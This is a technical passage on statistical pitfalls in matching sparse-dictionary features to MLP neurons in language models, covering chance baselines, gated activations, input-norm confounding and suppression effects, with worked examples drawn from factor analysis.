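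The average activation of a neuron over $m$ tokens has a sampling error of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the neuron's standard deviation, or 0.32 standard deviations for ten tokens. But an analyst who searches 512 neurons for the best match will pick out the largest error, which is typically about 3.2 times as big if the errors are roughly normal. With only ten active tokens, chance alone is therefore enough to make some neuron's average activation appear a full standard deviation higher or lower than usual when the feature is active. With 1,000 active tokens, this error falls to 0.1 standard deviations. These estimates treat tokens as independent, which they aren't. Forty active tokens from one document may all come from repetitions of the same phrase, so it is safer to estimate the error by resampling whole documents.

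Decoder weights also have a chance level. In a random unit vector over 512 neurons, a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.044$ in absolute value, and the largest is typically about 0.14. The largest in a dictionary of 4,096 random directions is about 0.22. So if a feature's largest weight on any neuron is 0.14, that is no evidence of alignment, even though it is three times the typical value.

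Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a feature's largest weights next to its highest correlations. For one feature that is active on 0.047% of tokens, the top weight is 0.13, or 0.7% of the sum of all the absolute weights, so the sum is about 19. A random direction over 512 coordinates would have a sum of about 18 and a largest positive coordinate of about 0.13, so a direction unrelated to any one coordinate could easily produce a list like this.

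The simplest baseline for correlations is to shuffle the feature's activations among the tokens and recompute the correlations. With 40 million tokens, the shuffled values are typically around 0.00016, and the largest of 512 is around 0.0005. Pairing each document's feature activations with another document's neuron activations would be better, because it preserves the similarity between nearby tokens. Either way, the baseline is very low, so a correlation of 0.01 can be well above it and still be too small to matter in practice.

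Gurnee and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, in which they multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix to replace the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The mixtures contain essentially the same information as the layer but no longer line up with its axes. The excess correlation is the highest correlation with any real neuron minus the highest correlation with any mixture. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an average excess above 0.5 when compared with neurons in other copies of the model. Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same threshold with 5 million tokens. The method also works for features. If a feature correlates at 0.4 with its best neuron and at 0.35 with its best random mixture, very little of the 0.4 is specific to that neuron.

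### Scale and rarity

Neurons in the same layer can vary by very different amounts, which raw weights don't reflect. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and decoder weights of 0.6 on neuron A and 0.3 on neuron B. If the neurons' standard deviations are 3 for A and 0.4 for B, the standardised weights are 0.6/3 = 0.2 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the ranking reverses. If the feature is uncorrelated with everything else in the reconstruction, it accounts for 4% of the variance in neuron A and 56% in neuron B. The feature is therefore much easier to see in neuron B's activity, even though the dictionary adds twice as much to neuron A.

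Standardised weights, as already noted, tend to be small for rare features. The size of the effect is easiest to work out for a feature $i$ that is either off or on, with activation $a$ when it is on. If it is on for a share $p$ of tokens, its standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A further measure is useful here, the shift when active:

$$\Delta_{ki} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_k \mid f_i > 0] - \mathbb{E}[x_k \mid f_i = 0]}{\sigma(x_k)}$$

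This is the difference in neuron $k$'s average activation between tokens where the feature is active and tokens where it isn't, measured in standard deviations of the neuron's activation. Computing it takes two more running totals, the number of tokens where the feature is active and the sum of the neuron's activations on those tokens.

Now suppose that the feature is independent of all the others and uncorrelated with the reconstruction error. Everything else then averages the same whether the feature is on or off, so the whole difference comes from the feature's own contribution, $D_{ki}a$. Therefore $\Delta_{ki} = D_{ki}a/\sigma(x_k)$. With no indirect part or residual, the standardised weight equals the correlation:

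$$s_{ki} = P_{ki} = \frac{D_{ki}\,a\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma(x_k)} = \Delta_{ki}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

A feature that is active on 0.13% of tokens and shifts a neuron's activation by 5 standard deviations has a correlation of 5 × 0.036 = 0.18 with that neuron. A feature that is active on 10% of tokens and shifts the activation by 0.6 standard deviations has the same correlation, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, but the relationships are very different. If the neuron's activations are roughly normal both on tokens with the feature and on tokens without it, a token with the rare feature will almost always activate the neuron more than a token without it. For the common feature, this happens only about two times in three.

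A rare feature can still have a high correlation with a neuron if little else activates the neuron. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the largest possible shift is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 28 standard deviations for a feature that is active on 0.13% of tokens. A neuron that exactly copied the feature would reach this maximum. A shift of 5 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.18 indicates that the neuron responds strongly to the feature but that most of its variance comes from something else. An auditor who used this neuron as an alarm would need to know the source of that variance, because other inputs may activate the neuron just as strongly.

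The equation between correlation and shift holds for any on–off feature, whether or not it is independent of other features. But when the feature tends to occur with others, the shift also includes their contributions, and neither the correlation nor the shift then equals the standardised weight. For features with graded activations, the equation is only approximate because faint and strong activations count equally in the shift. Setting a minimum activation for counting a feature as active makes the shift less sensitive to faint activations, but the analyst should then report that minimum with the result.

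### Neurons with two signs

The MLPs in current models complicate all of these measures because their neurons take large values of both signs. The usual design is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists as the choice in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. It is a gated MLP, and with $g$ for the projection that goes through the nonlinear function (the gate) and $u$ for the other, a neuron's activation is

$$x_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

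SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, never below about −0.28. The gate is open when $g$ is positive, and the activation then has the same sign as $u$. A negative activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector with its sign reversed.

A neuron can promote a word by having a negative activation. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative. A feature for contexts where "John" comes next would probably correlate negatively with this neuron, so an analyst who kept only positive correlations would miss the match.

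A neuron's positive and negative activations may also have unrelated roles, in which case a single correlation mixes them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of +5 whenever feature A is on, −5 whenever feature B is on, and zero otherwise. Each feature is on for 1% of tokens, and the two are never on together. The neuron's positive activations copy A exactly, but A's correlation with the neuron is only 0.71 because half of the neuron's variance comes from B. In a worse case, a single feature might push a neuron up by 4 standard deviations in half of the feature's contexts and down by 4 in the other half. The correlation and the average shift would both be zero, even though the neuron responded strongly every time.

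The remedy is to split each neuron into a positive part, $\max(x_k, 0)$, and a negative part, $\max(-x_k, 0)$, and compute the correlation and shift for each part. In the first example, A then has a correlation of 1 with the positive part. Cammarata's "neuron poles" divide neurons this way, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do something similar when they match transcoder features to neurons.

Splitting a neuron into two parts by the sign of its activation may still not be enough, because a positive activation can arise when $g$ and $u$ are both positive or both negative. Gerstner and Schütze built their tool to show all four combinations of signs. They examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". From its weights they expected mostly positive activations, but $g$ was positive and $u$ negative on 67.7% of tokens, which makes the activation negative.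 The next word in the strongest of these cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both values were negative on 17.3% of tokens, and the strongest of these activations tended to come where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern when both values were positive. Splitting this neuron by the sign of its activation would group those cases with the "again" cases, so an analyst would have to split by the sign of the gate too.

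Older designs with a single input weight vector per neuron have a related problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in a small model trained on stories. Before the nonlinear function, the neuron's values have an average of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, are mostly on verbs of speech such as "whispered", and the lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are". Both ranges are at least 4 standard deviations from the average. The nonlinear function in this model is GELU, which turns large negative values into almost exactly zero, so the neuron's relation to "is" and "are" practically disappears from the activations passed to the rest of the network. An analyst will find this relation by correlating features with the values before GELU, but not with the values after it.

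### Strong and weak activations

A correlation uses every token, including the many on which a neuron is only weakly active. Gurnee and colleagues found that the values of most neurons in their models, before the nonlinear function, were close to normally distributed. In a normal distribution, the middle 94% of values account for about two thirds of the variance. If these middle values have little effect on the model, much of the variance in the denominator of a correlation is of little interest.

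Tigges and colleagues have the most direct evidence that weak activations matter less. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. On each token they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

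Strong activations were also easier to describe. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given this description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the high-activation range, the model could use the description to predict activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for a switched-off neuron undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions also helped in writing texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

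Cammarata reached similar conclusions from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The percentages depend on how far down the range of activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata notes that a strong activation can be defined by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and doubts that one standard would suit every neuron.

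These results are a reason to repeat the comparison between features and neurons with weak neuron activations set to zero. If a feature tracks only the neuron's strongest 3% of activations, the ordinary correlation may be modest even though the feature captures most of what the neuron does. It is harder to say where to put the cutoff, and the reply by inneratom-ai suggests that a cutoff from one model may not suit another. For that reply, inneratom-ai allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 models, 17 of them dense (without experts), had to keep per token.

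| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but even the lower figure is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because they left untouched, and did not count, a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, and choosing the strongest neurons from all of them together reduced this to 12%. A single behaviour can involve far fewer neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control subject–verb agreement. But zeroing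 everything outside a neuron's top and bottom 3% would remove activations that many models use, so the analysis with a cutoff should accompany the full correlation and not replace it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons have no activation on tokens that the router sends elsewhere. An analyst can treat those activations as zero or leave the tokens out, and the choice changes the correlation. Treating them as zero means the correlation partly measures whether the feature predicts the router's choice, while leaving the tokens out shows how well the feature matches the neuron itself. According to inneratom-ai, neurons in experts look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens they receive. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those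 models came from the grouping.

### Input norm as a common cause

Features and neurons can also correlate because some tokens have larger activation vectors than others. The encoder scores each feature by the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, which equals

$$\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})$$

so a vector with twice the norm (length) and the same direction doubles it for every feature at once. If a feature has an inner product of 3 and a bias of −1, its activation is 2, and doubling the vector raises it to 5. A feature with an inner product of 0.8 and the same bias goes from inactive to an activation of 0.6. The neuron activations double too, since they are the coordinates of the vector.

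In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) measured how much this affects a real dictionary. They trained two kinds of dictionary, each with 65,536 features, on the residual stream of Qwen3-8B. One used the ordinary inner product as its score. In the other, the score depended on the cosine and on the norm raised to a learned power, where a power of 1 would restore the inner product. The learned power was about 0.26 when all features shared one. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

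They then matched features between the two dictionaries, requiring an activation correlation of at least 0.7 and a decoder cosine above 0.7. This left 55,789 features of the ordinary dictionary without a match. These features had 86% of their nonzero activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, compared with the 25% expected if norm made no difference. The two dictionaries reconstructed activations about equally well overall. But averaged over eight tasks, the best single feature for a concept identified it with 81% accuracy in the cosine dictionary and 67% in the ordinary one. The ordinary dictionary was slightly ahead on sentiment.

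Part of this argument applies only to the residual stream. Many models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, so its norm has little effect on later computation. Most models do not rescale neuron activations before the MLP's second matrix, so their norm does affect the output. It may therefore be useful for a dictionary trained on neuron activations to represent the norm. But the norm can still create a correlation between a feature and a neuron that are otherwise unrelated.

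Suppose a feature is active on 10% of tokens, and 86% of those are in the quarter with the largest norms. Suppose also that a neuron's average activation is one standard deviation higher in that quarter than elsewhere. If the two are otherwise unrelated, the neuron's shift when the feature is active is 0.68 and their correlation is 0.20, well above the shuffled baseline. A partial correlation removes the common cause. With $\nu$ for the norm, or for membership of the high-norm quarter, it is

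$$s_{ki\cdot\nu} = \frac{s_{ki} - r_{k\nu}\,r_{i\nu}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{k\nu}^2)(1-r_{i\nu}^2)}}$$

where $r_{k\nu}$ and $r_{i\nu}$ are the correlations of the neuron and the feature with $\nu$. In the example these are 0.43 and 0.47. Their product is 0.20, so the partial correlation is zero. Since a very active neuron increases the norm itself, the analyst should compute the norm from the other neurons in the layer. Otherwise the correction could remove part of a real match.

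## How correlated features and suppression mislead

Like input norm, other features can affect the correlation between a feature and a neuron, because they may be active on the same tokens and also contribute to the neuron. The earlier variable with weights (0.7, 0) correlated with a factor that contributed nothing to it. Correlated features can also hide a real contribution or reverse its apparent sign, and these errors are harder to notice.

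### Features that push a neuron in opposite directions

Suppose a dictionary has one feature for chemistry and another for safety warnings. The two topics often occur together, so the features' activations correlate at 0.6. Assume that no other feature contributes to the neurons below and that the reconstruction error is uncorrelated with both features, so $S = P\Phi$.

Neuron B has a standardised weight of 0.8 on chemistry and −0.48 on safety warnings. Its correlations with the two features are

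$$(0.8,\ -0.48)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix} = (0.8 - 0.288,\ \ 0.48 - 0.48) = (0.512,\ 0)$$

Safety warnings lower neuron B's activation, but they tend to come with chemistry, which raises it. The two effects cancel, so the safety feature's correlation with the neuron is zero. The feature still helps to predict the neuron, although an analyst who looked only at correlations would conclude that the two are unrelated. Chemistry alone explains 0.512² = 0.26 of the neuron's variance. Together, the two features explain 0.8 × 0.512 + (−0.48) × 0 = 0.41 of it, which is the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the neuron.

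Neuron C has weights of 0.8 on chemistry and −0.2 on safety warnings. Its correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 with chemistry and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 with safety warnings. The safety feature lowers this neuron's activation too, but correlates positively with it.

To see the reversal in token counts, suppose each feature is either on or off, and each is on for 100 of 1,000 tokens. A correlation of 0.6 then means that both are on for 64 tokens. If the chemistry feature adds 8 to neuron C's activation and the safety-warning feature subtracts 2, the neuron's average activations, measured from its baseline, are as follows.

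| | Safety warnings on | Safety warnings off |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry on | 6 (64 tokens) | 8 (36 tokens) |
| Chemistry off | −2 (36 tokens) | 0 (864 tokens) |

In both rows, safety warnings lower the activation by 2. But the average activation is 3.12 over the 100 tokens with safety warnings and 0.32 over the other 900, because chemistry is on for 64% of the tokens with safety warnings and 4% of the rest. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* treats as a case of suppression.

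Another neuron, D, has weights of 0.8 and −0.8, so it responds to chemistry without safety warnings. Its correlations, 0.32 and −0.32, have the right signs, but each feature alone explains only 10% of the neuron's variance, while the two together explain 51%.

These neurons differ only in their weight on safety warnings, $w$. Since the weight on chemistry is always 0.8, the correlation with the safety feature is $0.48 + w$. This correlation has the wrong sign when $w$ is between −0.48 and 0, is zero when $w$ is −0.48, and has the right sign but too small a magnitude when $w$ is below −0.48.

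Sign reversals are especially likely when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose a feature for French text is on for 1% of tokens and a feature for French poetry is on for 0.1%, always within French text. These features correlate at about 0.31. If French adds 5 to a neuron and French poetry subtracts 2, the neuron averages 3 on French poetry and about 0.05 on everything else, so it correlates positively with the poetry feature. The correlation would reach zero only if the poetry feature subtracted almost 5. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that the narrower of two nested features raises the neuron.

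### Kinds of suppression

The vocabulary for these cases comes from regression, which predicts an outcome from several predictors. Here the outcome is a neuron's activation and the predictors are features. Horst introduced the term "suppressor" in 1941. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (Tzelgov and Henik, 1991), the name implies that the variable suppresses variance in other predictors that is irrelevant to the outcome. In neuron B, the part of the chemistry feature's variation that overlaps with safety warnings doesn't help predict the activation, and the negative weight on the safety feature removes it.

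*Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* distinguishes three kinds of suppression. In classical suppression, a variable has little or no correlation with the outcome but correlates with another predictor, as with the safety feature and neuron B. In negative suppression, a variable's weight and its correlation with the outcome have opposite signs, as with neuron C. In reciprocal suppression, two predictors both correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other.

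Neuron D is an example of reciprocal suppression with one sign changed. If an analyst recorded the absence of safety warnings instead of their presence, both predictors would correlate with the neuron at 0.32 and with each other at −0.6, and both weights would be 0.8. Among rare features, we should expect the version where the weights have opposite signs, because rare features cannot have strong negative correlations with each other.

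The table compares these neurons with the earlier example, using (0.7, 0) as neuron A's weights. It lists the mistakes an analyst could make about the safety feature by using only one measure.

| Neuron | Weights | Correlations | Case | Mistake from correlation alone | Mistake from weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0 | 0.70, 0.42 | Indirect correlation | Safety warnings raise the neuron | The neuron is no more active than usual on safety warnings |
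| B | 0.8, −0.48 | 0.512, 0 | Classical | Safety warnings do not affect the neuron | The neuron is less active than usual on safety warnings |
| C | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.68, 0.28 | Negative | Safety warnings raise the neuron | The neuron is less active than usual on safety warnings |
| D | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.32, −0.32 | Reciprocal | Safety warnings have only a small effect | The safety feature alone predicts the neuron well |

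Mistakes from relying on weights matter as much as mistakes from relying on correlations. An auditor who wanted to use neuron C to detect chemistry might see its negative weight on safety warnings and expect them to cause few false positives. In the example with 1,000 tokens, though, the neuron is much more active than usual on text with safety warnings, mostly because that text is often about chemistry.

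Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* gives a rule for predicting suppression from signs. If a predictor has a positive correlation with the outcome, its weight is larger than that correlation whenever the other predictor's weight and the correlation between the two predictors have opposite signs. Most sizeable correlations between sparse features are positive, so in a dictionary, suppression should mainly appear in neurons that have a positive weight on one feature and a negative weight on another that often occurs with it.

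Suppression is fairly common in psychological data. Tajik-Parvinchi and Cribbie reviewed 80 articles and fitted 925 models to a clinical dataset. In both, they found suppression in about 20% of cases, all in designs that adjust a later measurement for an earlier one. Maassen and Bakker, in *Suppressor Variables in Path Models*, found that suppression is relatively likely in models with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities like factors. They attribute this to the models' correction for measurement error. A dictionary makes no such correction, so their result may not carry over. The 20% figure can't be applied to dictionaries either, because the rate depends on how often correlated features have opposing weights.

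Suppression also occurs in the encoder, where the neurons are the predictors, and it produces the noise-cancelling weights described earlier. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output, have the same problem as these weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores for a simple classification task. Several methods give the suppressor a nonzero score when the inputs are correlated, and keeping only the highest-ranked inputs typically doesn't solve the problem.

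*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains that in an audit for discrimination, a high attribution score for a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, does not necessarily mean that the model bases its prediction on that attribute. The model may be using the attribute only to remove the variation it causes in other inputs. Similarly, a high attribution score for a neuron doesn't show that the neuron carries the feature's signal.

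### Suppression in two psychological datasets

Wu gives examples from real data. In the 24 ability tests given to schoolchildren, the four factors are usually labelled verbal, spatial, speed and memory. The fourth test, called Flags, has a weight of −0.23 on the verbal factor and a correlation of 0.20 with it. Its weight on the spatial factor is 0.73, and the spatial and verbal factors correlate at 0.55. Its weights on speed and memory are both 0.03, and those factors both correlate with the verbal factor at 0.40. The formula therefore gives

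$$-0.23 + 0.73 \times 0.55 + 0.03 \times 0.40 + 0.03 \times 0.40 = 0.20$$

Flags depends mainly on spatial ability, and children with high spatial ability tend to have high verbal ability too. This indirect part of the correlation is 0.40, which outweighs the negative weight. According to the model, verbal ability slightly hinders children of equal spatial ability on Flags, but an analyst who used only correlations would conclude that it helps a little. The Addition test has a similar reversal, with a weight of −0.28 on the spatial factor and a correlation of 0.10 with it.

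All 96 correlations in this dataset are positive, but 33 of the weights are negative. Most of these are tiny, and only three are −0.2 or lower. Wu's table has no standard errors, so many of the smaller negative weights could be due to sampling error. A difference in sign is a reason to look closer, but it is evidence of suppression only if the correlation and the weight are both clearly different from zero.

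Wu's other example comes from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, in which people answered 31 questions about psychological well-being. Six factors describe the answers, and six of the 15 correlations between pairs of factors are above 0.8 in absolute value. Each of the 31 questions has at least one weight that differs in sign from the matching correlation or is at least as large in absolute value.

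One item about coping with everyday demands has a weight of 1.29 on Factor 1. Unlike a correlation, a weight can exceed 1. The item's correlation with the factor is 0.69, because the indirect contributions from the other five factors add up to −0.60.

That weight is hard to interpret because the factors rarely vary separately. Factor 1 correlates with Factor 2 at −0.87. Among people with the same score on Factor 2, the standard deviation of Factor 1 is only $\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} = 0.49$, and holding the other four factors constant can only reduce it. The weight of 1.29 is therefore for a one-unit rise in Factor 1, which is at least twice its standard deviation when the other factors are held constant. Ranking items by their weights on Factor 1 would put this one first, even though two others have higher correlations with that factor.

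High correlations between predictors also make their weights less certain. According to *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, a low weight with a high correlation with the outcome indicates that predictors overlap, and a high weight with a low correlation with the outcome indicates suppression. But when predictors overlap heavily, sampling error can produce either pattern. For two predictors with a correlation of $\phi$, the standard errors of the weights are $1/\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$ times what they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.25 for a correlation of 0.6, 3.2 for 0.95, and 7.1 for 0.99. Opposing weights on two near-duplicate features are therefore much weaker evidence of suppression than the same weights on features for chemistry and safety warnings.

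### Whether to report the correlations

Factor analysts have disagreed about whether to report a correlation when the corresponding weight is zero. The dispute concerns confirmatory factor analysis, in which a researcher decides in advance which weights are zero, estimates the rest, and tests how well the model fits. Researchers who do this usually report only the weights. In 2003, Graham, Guthrie and Thompson argued that they should also report the correlations, because fixing a weight at zero does not make the correlation zero.

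Their example has six variables and two factors that correlate at 0.68. Variable A has a weight of 0.849 on Factor 1 and a weight fixed at zero on Factor 2, but its correlation with Factor 2 is 0.58, well above the usual threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A reader who saw only the weights might assume that variable A and Factor 2 were unrelated.

Wu lists further arguments for correlations. They show what a variable and a factor have in common, which helps an analyst interpret an unfamiliar factor. They also help to reveal suppression, which weights alone cannot do. Finally, a variable's correlation with a factor should stay about the same whichever other factors the model includes, while its weight can change.

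The last argument matters for dictionaries because their features vary with size and training. If a dictionary had the safety feature but not the chemistry feature, a least-squares decoder would give the safety feature a weight of 0.28 on neuron C, instead of −0.2. The safety feature's correlation with the neuron would stay the same, because its activations would be the same in both dictionaries. In practice, a different dictionary would probably learn a somewhat different safety feature, so the correlation would also change, but the missing chemistry feature alone would not change it.

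Wu objects that Graham and colleagues' correlation of 0.58 is "entirely" spurious. It equals 0.849 × 0.68, so all of it comes through Factor 1, as in the (0.7, 0) example. Wu and Zumbo (2017), in *Using Pratt's Importance Measures in Confirmatory Factor Analyses*, make the same calculation but are less critical. They compare it to the correlation between ice cream sales and drownings, which both increase in hot weather. They write that such a correlation contains useful information but that researchers should interpret it with caution.

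Factor 2 alone predicts about a third of the variance in variable A, whether or not it contributes anything directly. The correlation is misleading only when used to predict what would happen if Factor 2 changed and Factor 1 did not.

Wu's calculation also depends on the weight being zero, which the researcher assumed in advance. In a dictionary, training estimates every decoder weight, so a weight near zero is an estimate rather than an assumption, although it still depends on which other features the dictionary has.

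Researchers have often avoided the problem by requiring the factors to be uncorrelated, which makes weights and correlations equal. When Wu and Zumbo did this with Graham and colleagues' data, the chi-square statistic, which increases as a model fits worse, rose from 2.8 to 130.5, although the two models differed by only one parameter. An analyst who treated a dictionary's features as uncorrelated would likewise avoid the disagreement between the two measures by ignoring real correlations.

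### Pratt's measure

Wu's alternative is to combine the two quantities in a measure that Pratt proposed for regression in 1987. It multiplies the weight by the correlation and divides by the variance that all the predictors explain together. In the notation for dictionaries, feature $i$'s share of neuron $k$ is

$$d_{ki} = \frac{P_{ki}\,s_{ki}}{\sum_j P_{kj}\,s_{kj}}$$

As in the calculation for neuron B, the denominator equals the explained variance when the reconstruction error is uncorrelated with the features. If training has shrunk the activations, the denominator is slightly larger than the variance of the reconstruction, but the shares still add up to 1.

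Pratt's measure works well when a variable depends on two correlated factors in the same direction. Wu and Zumbo analysed 314 people's answers to 13 questions about looking after their health, using two factors that correlate at 0.818. One question has weights of 0.544 and 0.208 and correlations of 0.714 and 0.653. The correlations alone suggest that the factors are about equally important. Pratt's measure multiplies each weight by its correlation, which gives 0.388 and 0.136. These add up to the explained variance of 0.524, so the factors' shares are 74% and 26%. The measure also handles neuron A correctly, giving 100% to chemistry and nothing to safety warnings.

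Wu tested the measure on two questionnaires with several thousand respondents each, using half of each sample to choose which weights to keep and the other half to test how well the resulting model fitted. Wu kept the weights with a Pratt share of at least $1/(2p)$, half the average share, where $p$ is the number of factors. For comparison, Wu also chose weights by applying thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 to the pattern coefficients, the structure coefficients, and the loadings from uncorrelated factors.

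Pratt's measure did best on most indices of fit, but by a small margin. Its RMSEA, where lower is better, was 0.054 on one questionnaire and 0.045 on the other, compared with 0.058 and 0.047 when choosing by correlations above 0.4. The threshold for Pratt's measure would not suit a dictionary, since for 4,096 features it is about 0.01%, low enough to include many contributions of no practical importance.

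The measure has more serious difficulties with suppression. For neuron C, the products are 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544 for chemistry and −0.2 × 0.28 = −0.056 for safety warnings. They sum to 0.488, so the shares are 111% and −11%. A share of variance can't be negative, so these numbers can't be interpreted as shares of variance. The same thing happens in Wu's data, where the verbal factor has a share of −10% in the Flags test and the spatial factor has 106%. In another of Graham and colleagues' examples, a variable has a weight of −0.132 on a factor and a correlation of 0.529 with it, which gives a share of −9.9%.

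A negative share is at least a visible warning, but neuron B has no negative shares. Its shares are 100% for chemistry and 0% for safety warnings, the same as neuron A's. The safety feature's product is zero in neuron A because its weight is zero, and in neuron B because its correlation is zero. Removing the safety feature would not change how well an analyst could predict neuron A, but it would reduce the explained variance for neuron B from 0.41 to 0.26.

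Wu acknowledges that negative shares can result from suppression and recommends studying such cases separately. One suggestion, which Wu takes from earlier work on regression, is to measure a suppressor by how much it adds to the prediction:

$$\frac{R^2 - R^2_{\mathrm{NS}}}{R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the variance that all the predictors explain, and $R^2_{\mathrm{NS}}$ is the variance that the non-suppressors alone explain. For the safety feature, this index is 36% in neuron B and 5% in neuron C. It separates neuron B from neuron A, where it is zero. But the analyst must first identify the suppressors, which is possible only by comparing weights with correlations. Pratt's measure therefore can't replace this comparison, but it is a useful summary once the comparison has ruled out suppression.

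### Checking a feature and a neuron

The first step is to compare the signs and sizes of the standardised weight and the correlation. Opposite signs suggest negative suppression. A sizeable weight with a correlation near zero suggests classical suppression, while a sizeable correlation with a weight near zero suggests an indirect correlation. If the signs agree but the correlation is much smaller than the weight, other features are probably cancelling part of the contribution. The analyst should make this comparison for the neurons that rank highest on either measure, because a list of the safety feature's highest correlations would omit neuron B.

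If the two measures disagree, the analyst can rebuild the correlation by adding up the products in $P\Phi$. For neuron C and the safety feature, the safety feature itself contributes −0.20 and chemistry contributes 0.48, for a total of 0.28. The rebuilt value should match the correlation measured on the same text, apart from the residual term. A large gap means the feature is correlated with the reconstruction error on this neuron, so the features in the dictionary don't fully account for the correlation.

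The individual products show where the correlation comes from. They are best sorted by absolute value, because large positive and negative products can cancel and leave an unremarkable total. If one or two features supply most of the indirect part, their descriptions may explain it, as with chemistry and safety warnings. If the indirect part is spread across many features, a more general cause is more likely. For example, 1,000 features that each contribute 0.0003 add 0.3 to the correlation, although each contribution is too small to notice alone. Input norm could cause this pattern.

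Finally, the analyst can recompute the relation on tokens where the main contributing features are off. In the example with 1,000 tokens, chemistry is off for 900. On those tokens, neuron C averages −2 with safety warnings and 0 without, so the reversal disappears. University of Notre Dame's *Suppressor Effects* gives an everyday example from Head Start, an American preschool programme. Head Start helps the children who attend it, but they do worse at school than other children because they tend to come from poorer families. Participation and achievement therefore correlate negatively overall, but would correlate positively among children from similar economic backgrounds.

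This check needs enough tokens on which the feature of interest is active without the others. The example leaves 36 tokens out of 100, but the French poetry feature is never active without the French text feature. For poetry, the analyst can instead compare tokens within French text, where the average is 3 with poetry and 5 without. When both comparisons are possible, they should give about the same difference, as they do for neuron C. If they don't, the features' effects on the neuron depend on one another, and no single weight can describe them.

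Restricting the text can also introduce error, because a dictionary computes its features from the neurons. If the chemistry feature has a large encoder weight on neuron C, keeping only tokens where the feature is off will also tend to select tokens where the neuron is low for other reasons. Regressing the neuron on the safety feature and its main correlated features, using all the tokens, avoids this selection. Regression is also more practical when the indirect part comes from dozens of features, since few tokens will have all of them off.

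## When the dictionary's own weights are distorted

The checks for suppression assume that the decoder weights are correct. For a given set of features they are, because the decoder is a regression on those features. But training also determines the features, and blending correlated concepts can often lower the loss. (A concept here is something the network represents, whether or not the dictionary has a feature for it.) A blended feature has misleading weights on neurons, and any similarity computed from those weights has the same error. Researchers have studied this mostly on the residual stream and on synthetic data, where they know the concepts in advance, but the same arithmetic applies to neurons.

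### Too few active features

The sparsity of a dictionary is usually given as its L0, the average number of features active on a token. TopK dictionaries fix this number by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token. BatchTopK dictionaries instead fix the average over a batch of tokens.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for chemistry and one for safety warnings, each with an activation of 1 when its topic is present and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 tokens, 100 have chemistry alone, 100 have safety warnings alone, 100 have both and 700 have neither. Two features that copied the neurons would reconstruct the activations exactly if both could be active on the same token. But if only one feature may be active per token, the copies miss one neuron on each of the 100 tokens with both topics, for a total squared error of 100.

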